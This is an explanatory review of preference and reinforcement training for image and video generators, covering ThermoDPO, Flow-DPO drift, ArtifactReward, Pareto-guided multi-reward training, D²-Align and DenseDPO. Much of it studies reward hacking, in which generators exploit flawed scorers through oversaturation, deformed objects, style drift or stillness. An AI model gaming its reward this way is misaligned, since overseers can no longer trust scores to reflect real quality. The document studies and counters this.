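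The anchor also gives a guarantee. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is at least as large as any of its exponents, so the loss is at least t²·ℓ_w. This quantity has a simple meaning. A noised image equals the clean image plus t times the true velocity, so subtracting t times the predicted velocity gives the network's one-step reconstruction of the clean image. The squared distance between that reconstruction and the real winner is exactly t²·ℓ_w. If the winner lies on the surface of realistic images, then

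loss ≥ (distance from the reconstructed winner to the surface)²

A low loss therefore means that the network reconstructs this winner close to the surface. The bound is pointwise, so it applies to a given training image at a given noise level and does not cover images that the generator makes from fresh noise. Plain imitation of the winners satisfies the same bound, and the new finding is that a preference loss can too.

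The comparison has more influence when the temperature τ is high. As τ approaches zero, the loss approaches t² times the largest of 0, Δ_w − Δ_l and ℓ_w. The largest is usually ℓ_w, the winner's error, in which case training is a weighted form of imitation.

Han and colleagues reweighted the loss because its factor of t² almost removes the anchor in the last stages of generation, when the image is nearly finished. The weighted version drops t² and multiplies ℓ_w by (1 − t)², which makes the anchor strongest in those stages. The same distance bound holds for t up to 0.5, but it loosens at noisier levels, by a factor of 81 at t = 0.9. All the main results use the weighted version.

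### A surface with two hills

The first test used an exactly known surface, a strip in three dimensions with two hills and a dip between them. Points on the hills were winners and points in the dip were losers. Han and colleagues trained a small flow model to produce points on the surface, then trained it with each method for 10,000 steps. They counted a generated point as on the surface if it was within 0.15 of the correct height. The score is the average of the share of points on the surface and the share that are both on the surface and on a hill.

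| | Above a hill | On the surface | Both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% | 0.858 |
| Flow-DPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Flow-DPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% | 0.629 |
| Flow-DPO plus training on winners, β = 1 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 82.9% | 0.857 |
| ThermoDPO (weighted), β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% | 0.899 |

With a small β, Flow-DPO moved most points to the correct horizontal positions but left none on the surface. With a large β, the points stayed on the surface, but fewer than half reached a hill. An intermediate value, β = 10, also worked poorly, with a score of 0.033. This is a clear example of drift, since nothing else in this setting could explain the result.

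It also allows a comparison of other remedies, at the best of the four values of β that Han and colleagues tried. Diffusion-SDPO reached 0.644, mostly by staying on the surface, with 42% of points above a hill. *Linear-DPO* (2026) reached 0.761. χPO, which has a stronger penalty than KL, reached 0.628, no better than Flow-DPO. However, χPO's designers derived it for probabilities, not velocity errors.

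However, imitating the winners does nearly as well as ThermoDPO. Training for ten times as many steps raised imitation's score to 0.954, and on four other surfaces ThermoDPO led it by only 0.004 to 0.024 after normal training. The version of ThermoDPO for which the theory is cleanest did much worse, with a best score of 0.68. The weighted version's score varied only from 0.888 to 0.899 as β went from 1 to 500. Since the temperature is t/β, a large β puts the loss close to its imitation limit. Much of the method's success here probably comes from the anchor.

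This test suits imitation particularly well, because the winners cover everything that the model is supposed to learn. Real preference data never does.

### Rendering text in images

The second test used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), a flow model, and a deliberately narrow reward. Software read the text in each image and compared it with the text specified in the prompt. For each of 1,000 prompts, Han and colleagues generated 64 images and kept the best and worst as a pair. Training on such pairs does not reward realism in the rest of the image.

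They then measured text accuracy and three scores that were not part of the reward: GenEval, HPSv3 (a preference score) and UniReward (another learned score). The results depend on guidance strength, which controls how strongly generation follows the prompt. The table uses a strength of 4.5. Each gain is the average of the four percentage changes from the untuned model at the same strength.

| | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward | Average gain |
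|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned SD3.5-M | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 | – |
| Winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 | 13.1% |
| Flow-DPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 | −8.6% |
| Flow-DPO plus KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 | 13.8% |
| Flow-DPO plus training on winners | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 | 3.10 | 13.8% |
| ThermoDPO (weighted) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 | 16.0% |

Flow-DPO showed the expected reward hacking, raising text accuracy by 18.6% but lowering the other three measures. ThermoDPO raised text accuracy by 47.5% over the untuned model and also improved the other three. On a second generator, FLUX.2-klein, Flow-DPO improved text accuracy more than ThermoDPO did but again lowered the other three scores, while ThermoDPO raised all four.

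ThermoDPO's lead depends on how the scores are combined. Text accuracy changed far more than the other measures, so it dominates the average. On the three measures that the reward ignored, training on the winners alone gained 9.0% on average and ThermoDPO gained 5.5%. At a guidance strength of 2.0, still measured against the untuned model at 4.5, ThermoDPO gained only 4.7% on average, while Flow-DPO plus training on winners gained 9.3%. ThermoDPO balances learning the reward and preserving the image well, but it is not the best method for either.

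Automatic scores can also miss the damage. Han and colleagues noticed a loss of quality in images from Flow-DPO with a KL penalty, even though its HPSv3 score was only 1.2% below the untuned model's. In direct comparisons, ThermoDPO's images were generally judged better on visual quality and were competitive on text accuracy. One of the researchers judged all the comparisons, which used 30 prompts, so they need repeating with independent judges.

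Another way to protect a generator is to keep using its original weights. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) applies preferences learned through DPO as guidance during image generation. It reports that this method achieves higher win rates than DPO on SDXL and keeps the original model's fidelity.

### When leaving the region helps

Han and colleagues concede that moving beyond the pretrained region can be useful when the starting model is weak. The winning images in Pick-a-Pic were better than most of what SD 1.5 could make, and imitating them improved the model. By the strict definition, a weak model that learns to draw something it could never draw before has drifted, and that improvement would have been impossible under the formula π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Drift is harmful when it takes a model away from realistic images, but a model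 can move away from its previous outputs without becoming less realistic.

The difference matters for ThermoDPO too, because its anchor pulls the model towards the winners, not towards M₀. In the SD3.5-M experiment, the model had generated the winners itself, so the two targets matched. If better models had generated the winners, the anchor could pull a weak generator out of its pretrained region, probably improving it. If worse models had generated them, as when SDXL is trained on Pick-a-Pic, the anchor might lower quality. Han and colleagues tested neither case with images, and their guarantee assumes that the winners are realistic.

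Some evidence suggests that keeping a generator tightly constrained to its reference model can reduce performance. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, update the reference model during training so that the generator can explore further from its starting point. Combined with a change that balances learning across noise levels, this improved on Diffusion-DPO on human preference benchmarks. A fixed reference model is a sensible default for a generator that is already good, but there is less reason to use one when the generator is poor, because it has less quality to preserve.

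### Realism and internal consistency

These experiments mostly measure realism, general appeal and prompt alignment, which depend only partly on internal consistency. A portrait may be oversaturated but have matching eyes, or be well lit but have a hand that joins the arm at the wrong place. The fall in GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.23 on FLUX.1-dev could reflect deformed objects, but it could also reflect missing objects or wrong colours. *Linear-DPO* reports fewer distortions, but its scores measure preference, aesthetics and prompt alignment. Han and colleagues asked human raters about coherence, but only as part of a single judgement of visual quality.

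The closest thing to a consistency measurement is the flicker score in Xu and colleagues' video experiments, where a higher number means smoother changes between frames. On Wanx2.1 it rose from 0.975 in the original model to 0.981 with VideoDPO and 0.992 with Policy-Guided DPO. But a video can also score well when an object changes shape smoothly or when nothing moves.

The remedies protect consistency only indirectly. A model that reconstructs the winners well should keep much of what it learned in pretraining about how objects fit together. But the denoising error is summed over the whole image, and a misplaced finger affects few pixels, so the error can stay low even when the hand is wrong. The anchor also preserves any faults in the winners. In the text experiment, the reward scored only the lettering, so an image with a correct sign and a badly drawn hand could still win.

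## Image generators trained against a single reward model

The evidence on deformed objects is more direct for generators trained by reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, DeepSeek's open image generator, to get higher scores from several automatic scorers. Training used neither DPO nor preference pairs, so the generator's faults cannot come from DPO's loss.

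### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong and colleagues' experiment, published in January 2026, used three scorers. HPS, the Human Preference Score, is a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Grounding DINO, an object detector, rewarded images that contained the objects named in the prompt. The third scorer, a fine-tuned language model that accepts images, rated how well each image matched its prompt. The team trained against each scorer alone and against HPS and Grounding DINO together. Training took about 3,000 steps, but the curves for HPS alone stop at step 1,200 because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

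Each reward mostly improved the scores that resembled it. Training with HPS as the reward raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but object detection and prompt alignment got worse. Training with the detector or the prompt-alignment model raised that model's score, but human preference scores, aesthetic quality and technical image quality fell. Combining HPS and the detector gave steadier but more moderate gains. Three broader scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, showed no consistent rise under any of the four rewards. The 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro behaved much like the 1-billion-parameter version.

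Training on HPS led to images with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and adding the detector did not correct this. *NormGuard* (2026) reports similar colour bias, along with over-sharpening and unnatural lighting, in generators trained on HPS or PickScore. The detector and the prompt-alignment model led to plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle.

Hong and colleagues also inspected images and found failures of internal consistency under all four rewards. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, limbs and outlines appeared twice, and a human body merged with a bear's head. The study's automatic measure of such faults showed no meaningful improvement under any of the rewards. This is good evidence that the rewards do not remove deformed objects, but it does not show that training created them.

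### Scorers that miss deformed objects

To find out why the rewards had so little effect on these faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Each pair contained two images for the same prompt, one that human annotators judged free of visible faults and one that they judged to have them. The researchers then recorded which image each scorer rated higher.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
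|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Prompt-alignment model | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did no better than chance, since a coin tossed 202 times would give between 87 and 115 heads about 95% of the time. The Aesthetic Score and MANIQA did worse than chance, and training on either could encourage deformed objects.

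The detector and the prompt-alignment model have a different weakness, which is that each gave both images the same score on more than 70% of pairs. When their scores differed, they were usually right. Reinforcement learning works from differences in score, so a tie does not train the generator to avoid the flawed version. In one pair, for a handbag to the left of a toaster, the detector gave both images 0.9. The prompt-alignment model gave the flawed image 1.0 and the clean one 0.60, and HPS also scored the flawed image higher.

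### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues' remedy is a further reward, ArtifactReward, which penalises visible faults. It is an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, with a carefully tuned instruction. The instruction asks whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the model's probability of answering "no", as a share of "yes" and "no" together:

R = p_no / (p_no + p_yes)

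If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Tuning the instruction required only about 200 generated images, some with faults and some without. The procedure starts with a plain question and collects the images the model misclassifies. A language model reviews samples of these errors and rewrites the instruction to correct them. The procedure keeps the versions that make the right answers most probable, then repeats. One resulting instruction covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

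ArtifactReward's 161 correct pairs would be weaker evidence of its accuracy if they overlapped with the images used for tuning. Using it as part of the training reward is a better test. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings on WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge.

| | Fit with prompt | Realism | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, original | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 |
| HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 |
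| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 |
| Detector | 0.2905 | 0.4100 | 0.4395 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.3150 | 0.5550 | 0.5065 |
| HPS + detector | 0.3185 | 0.4805 | 0.5960 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.3335 | 0.5765 | 0.5210 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, original | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.4255 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |

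Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every case, but with HPS it lowered the rating for looks, from 0.6115 to 0.5470 in the smaller model. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. The results for the detector support this explanation, because those images had no exaggerated colour to begin with and their rating for looks rose when ArtifactReward was added.

Training against HPS raised the smaller model's ratings for looks, realism and fit with the prompt above those of the original model, so it helped overall despite the hacking. In the larger model, it raised the rating for looks but lowered the other two, which is much closer to over-optimisation. The larger model started with higher ratings on all three measures, so they had more room to fall.

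The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, LMM4LMM. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the perception score from 0.424 to 0.446, but adding it to HPS and the detector raised the score only from 0.448 to 0.449. Both benchmarks use AI models as judges. ArtifactReward is also a proxy, and with enough training a generator might learn to produce faults that Qwen fails to detect.

### The KL penalty

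A KL penalty is a more common defence, but Liang, Zhang and Yang report in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (May 2026) that it mostly delays over-optimisation. They trained SD 1.5 and SD3.5-M with a method designed to improve credit assignment. A second network, the critic, starts as a copy of the generator and learns to predict the final reward from a partly denoised image, so each denoising step gets its own feedback. This raises the reward efficiently, which also makes flaws in the reward easy to see.

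The reward rose more slowly with a KL penalty, but runs with and without the penalty produced images with similar faults when they reached similar rewards. Liang and colleagues compared the images by eye and give no figures. Their finding agrees with Gao and colleagues' result that a KL penalty on a language model was in effect equivalent to stopping training early.

In the formula π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), a larger KL penalty weight β weakens the effect of both reward errors and real improvements. The penalty did preserve variety in the Flow-GRPO experiment with PickScore.

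A more selective penalty might do better. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes GARDO, a method that penalises images whose reward is uncertain. GARDO also updates the reference model gradually, so the generator can keep improving. Like an ensemble of reward models, the penalty can only help with errors that show up as uncertainty.

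### Adding a second reward

Liang and colleagues also trained on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects. With GenEval as the only reward, the generator drew the requested objects but often simplified the background or left it out. Adding HPS produced richer scenes without losing the requested objects. It also reduced and delayed the hacking, but shortcuts could still dominate in long runs, so Liang and colleagues still recommend early stopping.

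The table shows how much SD3.5-M lost on each score when it was trained on three equally weighted rewards. Each figure in the middle column comes from a separate model trained on that score alone.

| | Before training | Trained on this score alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| CLIP (fit with prompt) | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 |

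Joint training kept 93% of the gain on GenEval, 73% on HPS and 66% on CLIP. (The original model scores far lower on GenEval here than in the text-rendering experiment, largely because Liang and colleagues turned guidance off.) These figures show how much adding the second reward reduced the gains, while the evidence that it helps again comes from the images themselves.

A second reward helps most when it covers something the first one misses. For example, HPS covers backgrounds, which GenEval does not. But neither HPS nor the object detector reliably gives deformed objects a lower score, which probably explains why combining them for Janus-Pro did not get rid of the deformed objects.

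### A ceiling for each prompt

Choosing the weights for several rewards takes much trial and error. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (May 2026), Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue that no choice of weights solves the underlying problem. They start from the finding that each prompt has its own maximum attainable reward. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and scored them with ICT, which measures how fully an image represents its prompt. Both the range of scores and the highest score differed between prompts.

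Suppose the best acceptable image for one prompt scores 0.7 and the best for another scores 0.9. For the first prompt, any image that scores above 0.7 must by definition be unacceptable. A target of 0.9 for both prompts therefore pushes the first one towards bad images. Ba and colleagues trace reward hacking to the common loss

C − (weighted sum of the rewards)

in which C is the same for every prompt. This diagnosis is not quite right, because C is a constant and has no effect on the gradient, so changing it would not change training. The real trouble is that this loss never reaches a point where a prompt is finished. Giving each prompt its own target provides one.

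With several rewards, the target is the Pareto frontier, the set of images that no other image dominates. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Ba and colleagues estimate the frontier by generating 50 images per prompt before training. This estimate reflects the best the generator can already do, which may be well below the best achievable scores.

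Training then moves weaker images towards the frontier by optimal transport, which here means matching the two sets of images so that the total squared distance between their scores is as small as possible. In an invented example, two frontier images score (0.9, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.8) on two rewards, and two weaker images score (0.7, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6). Matching them in that order gives a total squared distance of 0.16, or 0.08 for each pair, while the opposite matching gives 0.32. Optimal transport picks the first matching, so each weaker image moves towards the frontier image with a similar balance of rewards. Real training uses a slightly smoothed version of this matching.

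The method also drops unreliable rewards. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares new images with examples of the damage each reward typically causes. When it detects damage, the method drops the reward judged responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In tests by Ba and colleagues, CLIP predicted people's choices 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP, another preference model, 88.5%. In the main run, the method dropped HPS at step 200 because of oversaturation and vertical stripes, and CLIP at step 600 because of pixelated textures. Once only ICT and HP remained and training was stable, it replaced the fixed frontier with one built from the generator's newest images.

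Simple statistics would not have been enough to make these decisions. For one prompt, Ba and colleagues calculated the KL divergence of each reward's score distribution from a reference distribution. At step 200 it jumped for all four rewards, for example from 9.2 to 20.0 for HPS and from 5.5 to 19.4 for CLIP. The jump showed that something had gone wrong, but not which reward had caused it. Human experts blamed HPS because of how the images looked. The average HPS score for that prompt was falling at the time, whereas a hacked score usually rises.

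Ba and colleagues tested the method on SD3.5-Turbo. They counted how often a new image beat the original model's image on several rewards at once, because average scores can hide damage. Training on HPS alone improved HPS on 88% of prompts but improved all four rewards on only 8%, barely more than the 6% expected if each reward independently had an even chance of improving.

| | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four rewards | Worse on all four |
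|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Four rewards, best result from four sets of weights | 29.5% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Prompt-specific targets without optimal transport, better of two versions | 29.8% | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| Full method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

The third row does not fit the theory well, because prompt-specific targets alone did about as well as an ordinary weighted sum. In a separate comparison, the fixed frontier with optimal transport and all four rewards gave 34.1% in the first column. Dropping the weak rewards raised this to 38.5%, and updating the frontier during training raised it to 48.0%. The ceilings therefore seem useful mainly when combined with the other parts.

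ICT and HP were also training rewards, and both come from earlier work by some of the same researchers. A human study gives more independent support. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the full method to the original model 76% of the time and to one of the weighted sums 80%. They preferred it to training on HP alone only 61% of the time, so much of the benefit may come from choosing a better reward model.

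### Unrequested people, cartoons and lettering

A generator can also drift in ways that leave its objects intact. Liu, Yang and colleagues (February 2026) describe two examples in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*. They built a reward model from SD3.5-M itself, then trained the generator against it with a faster version of Flow-GRPO. PickScore, which was not used in training, rose with the reward at first but later stalled or fell. By step 780, some images included people the prompt had not mentioned, and others had shifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt did not specify a realistic style. A KL penalty and tighter limits on each update delayed these changes, as Liang and colleagues' work would predict.

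Unrequested lettering is another example. *StepX-OPD* (2026) describes an early case in which a generator trained on a vision-language reward printed "sixx ttutttas" across a picture of eight turtles.

These faults need different checks. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) penalises garbled text by examining each image alone, much as ArtifactReward does. Style drift may be impossible to recognise in a single image, since a cartoon is a reasonable response to many prompts. For faults of this kind, the method compares the image with one the frozen original model made for the same prompt. Such checks cover only failures developers already know about, and *PAST* (August 2026) still describes reward hacking in diffusion models as unresolved.

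### Preference mode collapse

Training can also make a generator settle on a narrow range of images that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference mode collapse. It differs from internal inconsistency, as the example of the identical terriers showed.

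In December 2025 they measured it on FLUX.1-dev with 3,200 prompts that asked for different kinds of people, artistic styles, layouts and lighting. The test therefore also depends on prompt alignment. It measures whether a generator can still produce variety on request, rather than how much its images for one prompt differ. Lower numbers are better for faces, and higher numbers are better for everything else.

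| | HPS v2.1 | GenEval | Faces | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS + CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align, HPS | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Training on HPS alone cut the style score by three quarters. Adding CLIP as a second reward recovered much of the lost variety, but styles, layouts and tones were still less varied than the original model's.

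Chen and colleagues' own method, D²-Align, corrects the reward instead. HPS turns the image and the prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how closely they point in the same direction. It tends to overrate glossy images, but Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy image's score. D²-Align learns a numerical equivalent of such a word, a vector b, while the generator is frozen. With e as the prompt's embedding, and e₊ and e₋ as e + b and e − b rescaled to length 1, the corrected embedding is

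e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5

Apart from the rescaling, this equals e + 2b. The method chooses the b that gives the frozen generator's images the highest scores, then trains the generator on the corrected reward. This probably works because ordinary images already score well under the corrected reward, so making them glossier raises the score less.

The last two rows of the table can be compared fairly because they have the same HPS and GenEval scores, and D²-Align does better on all four measures of variety. D²-Align is less likely to help with deformed objects, because it changes only the prompt's embedding, and HPS could hardly distinguish clean images from flawed ones in Hong and colleagues' test.

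## Video generators that learn to avoid motion

A video generator has more chances to make visible mistakes when objects move. Limbs can bend the wrong way, faces can change shape and edges can flicker. In June 2025, Wu and colleagues pointed out that this distorts preference training. People comparing two clips tend to choose the one with fewer faults, which is often the one with less movement, so DPO teaches the generator to make stiller videos. Wu and colleagues' remedy, DenseDPO, changes both the pairs and the labels. The wider problem remains open, and *Video Generation Models*, a 2026 survey of post-training methods by Li, Gu and colleagues, still lists the trade-off between stability and expressiveness among the field's challenges.

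### Why the stiller clip wins

Developers usually make a preference pair by generating two clips for one prompt from independent random noise. The clips differ in layout and movement as well as quality. One may be clean but nearly static, while the other moves as requested but has distorted limbs. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to consider prompt alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency. Of these, only prompt alignment gives credit for movement, and only if the prompt calls for it.

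This bias can arise even if annotators have no preference for stillness. Suppose half of a generator's clips are nearly still and half are lively, with faults in 20% of the still clips and 60% of the lively ones. Annotators choose a clean clip over a faulty one and otherwise declare a tie. When a still clip is compared with a lively one, the still clip wins 48% of the time and the lively clip 8%. Excluding ties, the still clip wins six comparisons out of seven, so the generator can learn to favour stillness itself. Even a generator that learned only to avoid faults would produce less motion, because two thirds of the clean clips are still.

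Wu and colleagues compare this to the length bias in language models.

### How much motion DPO removes

They measured the effect on their own text-to-video flow model, generating two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts. Two annotators labelled each pair, and a reviewer corrected mistakes. Removing ties left about 10,000 pairs. They trained the model with the Flow-DPO loss and a constant β.

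The tests used two sets of prompts that call for difficult movement, VideoJAM-bench and MotionBench. VisionReward, a video reward model that scores several qualities separately, includes a score for dynamic degree, or strength of motion. Ordinary DPO lowered this score from 0.680 to 0.535 on VideoJAM-bench and from 0.840 to 0.709 on MotionBench. VBench's measure of dynamic degree also fell, from 84.2 to 80.3 on VideoJAM-bench and from 83.7 to 72.6 on MotionBench. Imitation training on real videos changed these scores much less, which suggests that the preference pairs caused the drop.

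Wu and colleagues cite two earlier studies that recorded the same loss of motion, VisionReward with the generator CogVideoX and VideoDPO with VideoCrafter2. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *McSc* that VideoDPO lowered VideoCrafter2's dynamic degree on VBench from 42.5 to 32.6. VideoDPO ranks clips with automatic scores, so human annotators are not the only source of the bias.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary DPO raised VisionReward's temporal consistency score on VideoJAM-bench from 0.354 to 0.636. Some of this gain may be real, but a still clip can also score well. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* by altering finished videos. One copy showed every second frame twice, another showed every fourth frame four times, and a third repeated the first frame throughout. A common consistency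 measure, which compares neighbouring frames using the image network DINO, rose from 0.869 for the originals to 0.919, 0.950 and 1.000 respectively. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without a separate measure of motion.

### Making both clips move alike

DenseDPO starts from a real video x and makes both clips of a pair from it. It mixes the video with noise,

(1 − η)·x + η·ε

using a different noise sample ε for each clip, and the generator then removes the noise. The number η sets how much of the original is lost. The early steps of denoising largely determine a video's overall movement, and this procedure skips them. With 40 steps and η = 0.75, for example, the generator performs only the last 30. The two clips therefore inherit the movement of the real video but differ in details such as hands and faces.

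Wu and colleagues drew the noise level η at random between 0.65 and 0.8 for each pair of clips. They also tried using a different η for each clip in a pair. The clip with less noise usually won, and the DPO loss fell quickly, but the generator's videos did not improve. Wu and colleagues suspect the generator had learned to recognise statistical traces of the noise level instead of the faults that people objected to.

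The real videos came from a collection of about 55,000, filtered for quality and strength of motion. GPT-4o also checked that the captions described demanding movement. Starting from a real video makes the generator's task easier, so it more often produces lively clips without faults, which can serve as winners.

StructuralDPO applies ordinary DPO to these matched pairs. In the earlier example, every comparison would be between two lively clips or two still ones, so stillness could no longer predict the winner.

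### One label for each second

Faults often affect only part of a clip. One clip may have a distorted hand in the first second and the other a distorted face in the fourth. An annotator who gives the pair a single label must either call it a tie, which wastes the pair, or pick a winner, which marks that clip's faulty seconds as better too. Matched clips show the same action at the same time, so annotators can compare them second by second. When Wu and colleagues collected such labels, each clip won at least one second in more than 60% of pairs.

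Call the clips A and B. For each segment f, let Δ_A,f be the trained network's velocity error on clip A minus the reference network's, and define Δ_B,f in the same way. The label l_f is +1 if A is better in that segment and −1 if B is better, and tied segments drop out. The DenseDPO loss is

−log σ( −β · Σ_f l_f · (Δ_A,f − Δ_B,f) )

Suppose clip A is better in seconds 1, 2 and 5 and clip B is better in seconds 3 and 4. A single label for the whole clip would probably favour A. The table compares two possible networks at β = 10, using invented values of Δ_A,f − Δ_B,f. A negative value means training has favoured clip A in that second.

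| | Second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 | Second 4 | Second 5 | Whole-clip loss | Segment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better clip | A | A | B | B | A | | |
| First network | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.201 | 0.554 |
| Second network | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.03 | 0.554 | 0.201 |

The first network favours A in every second. With a single label, its differences add up to −0.15, which gives a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201. With segment labels, seconds 3 and 4 reduce the margin to 0.3 and the loss rises to 0.554. The second network favours the better clip in each second, so its loss is 0.554 with a single label and 0.201 with segment labels. Whole-clip training therefore moves the generator towards A's faults in seconds 3 and 4, while segment training moves it away from them.

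The segments still share one σ. The first network has a positive margin even though it is wrong about two seconds. If the other three improved enough, the updates would fade before it corrected those two. A separate loss for each segment would avoid this, but Wu and colleagues do not report testing one. In practice, they average the loss over the labelled parts of a clip instead of summing it, and train only on clips where more than 20% of the segments are decided.

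### What the two changes achieve

The table gives results on VideoJAM-bench. The first four scores come from VisionReward and the last from VBench.

| | Prompt alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Dynamic degree | Dynamic degree (VBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 | 84.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 | 80.3 |
| Matched pairs alone (StructuralDPO) | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 84.7 |
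| DenseDPO | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 | 85.4 |

Matching the pairs recovered most of the lost motion but lost some of DPO's other gains. Adding segment labels restored those gains and brought motion back to the base model's level. On MotionBench, VBench's dynamic degree was 80.0 for matched pairs alone and 84.7 for DenseDPO, compared with 83.7 for the base model. Human raters comparing clips from the VideoJAM-bench prompts also found DenseDPO's much more dynamic than ordinary DPO's and about as good in other respects.

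DenseDPO achieved this with 10,000 labelled pairs, compared with 30,000 for each of the other two methods. This saved annotators little time, because labelling every second of 10,000 pairs took about as long as giving 30,000 pairs one label each. But DenseDPO made better use of its pairs, since more than 80% had at least one segment with a winner, whereas only about a third of the pairs with whole-clip labels had a winner.

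The improvement comes from using the segment labels in the loss rather than from better judgements, even though one second is easier to assess than five. Wu and colleagues tested this by combining each pair's segment labels into one label by majority vote and training StructuralDPO on the result. It scored about the same as before, with 0.342 for visual quality and 0.645 for dynamic degree.

### Why matched pairs alone lowered quality

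One reason is that two clips made from the same real video show much the same content, so comparing them presumably gives little information about which content fits the prompt.

Wu and colleagues also trace the problem to the parts of the picture that the two clips share. Most of these parts look right because they come from the real video. But a fault elsewhere in the losing clip can disturb the network's predictions for the shared parts, making its error on them larger in the losing clip than in the winning one. DPO trains the network to lower its error on the winning clip and raise it on the losing clip, and the clip with the larger error has more influence on the training.

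For instance, suppose the network's prediction at a shared pixel is off by 0.10 for the winner and 0.12 for the loser. The difference between the squared errors is 0.0100 − 0.0144 = −0.0044. If a change in the weights moves both predictions 0.01 further from the correct value, the difference becomes 0.0121 − 0.0169 = −0.0048. The loss has improved, but the network is now worse at reproducing a part of the video that was correct in both clips. This is another form of the displacement seen in language models trained on pairs of similar answers.

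To test the premise, the researchers blurred a central patch covering 6.25% of each of 5,195 photographs. They then measured the errors of the image generator FLUX.1-dev on the original and blurred versions, using the same noise for both, as developers often do in DPO training. In the untouched area around the patch, the error was larger for the blurred version, and the gap grew with the amount of blur. The test confirms that the harmful imbalance exists before training, but the researchers did not track it through a training run.

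Segment labels help because tied seconds no longer contribute to the loss. This only reduces the problem, because the clips still share many pixels in the seconds where one is preferred. Wu and colleagues say labels for individual pixels would be ideal.

### Human and automatic labels

Labelling every second of every clip takes a lot of work, so the researchers also tried GPT o3, a general reasoning model that accepts images. They gave it frames from both clips and asked which had fewer faults. They asked twice, reversing the order of the clips the second time, and recorded a tie if the answers disagreed. This improved accuracy on short segments by about 10%.

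On one-second segments, GPT o3 agreed with people 70.0% of the time, slightly below VisionReward's 72.5%. On whole five-second clips, agreement fell to 53.5% for GPT o3 and 62.1% for VisionReward. When GPT o3 judged each second separately and the majority verdict was used, its agreement on whole clips rose to 70.6%. This works only because the clips are aligned in time.

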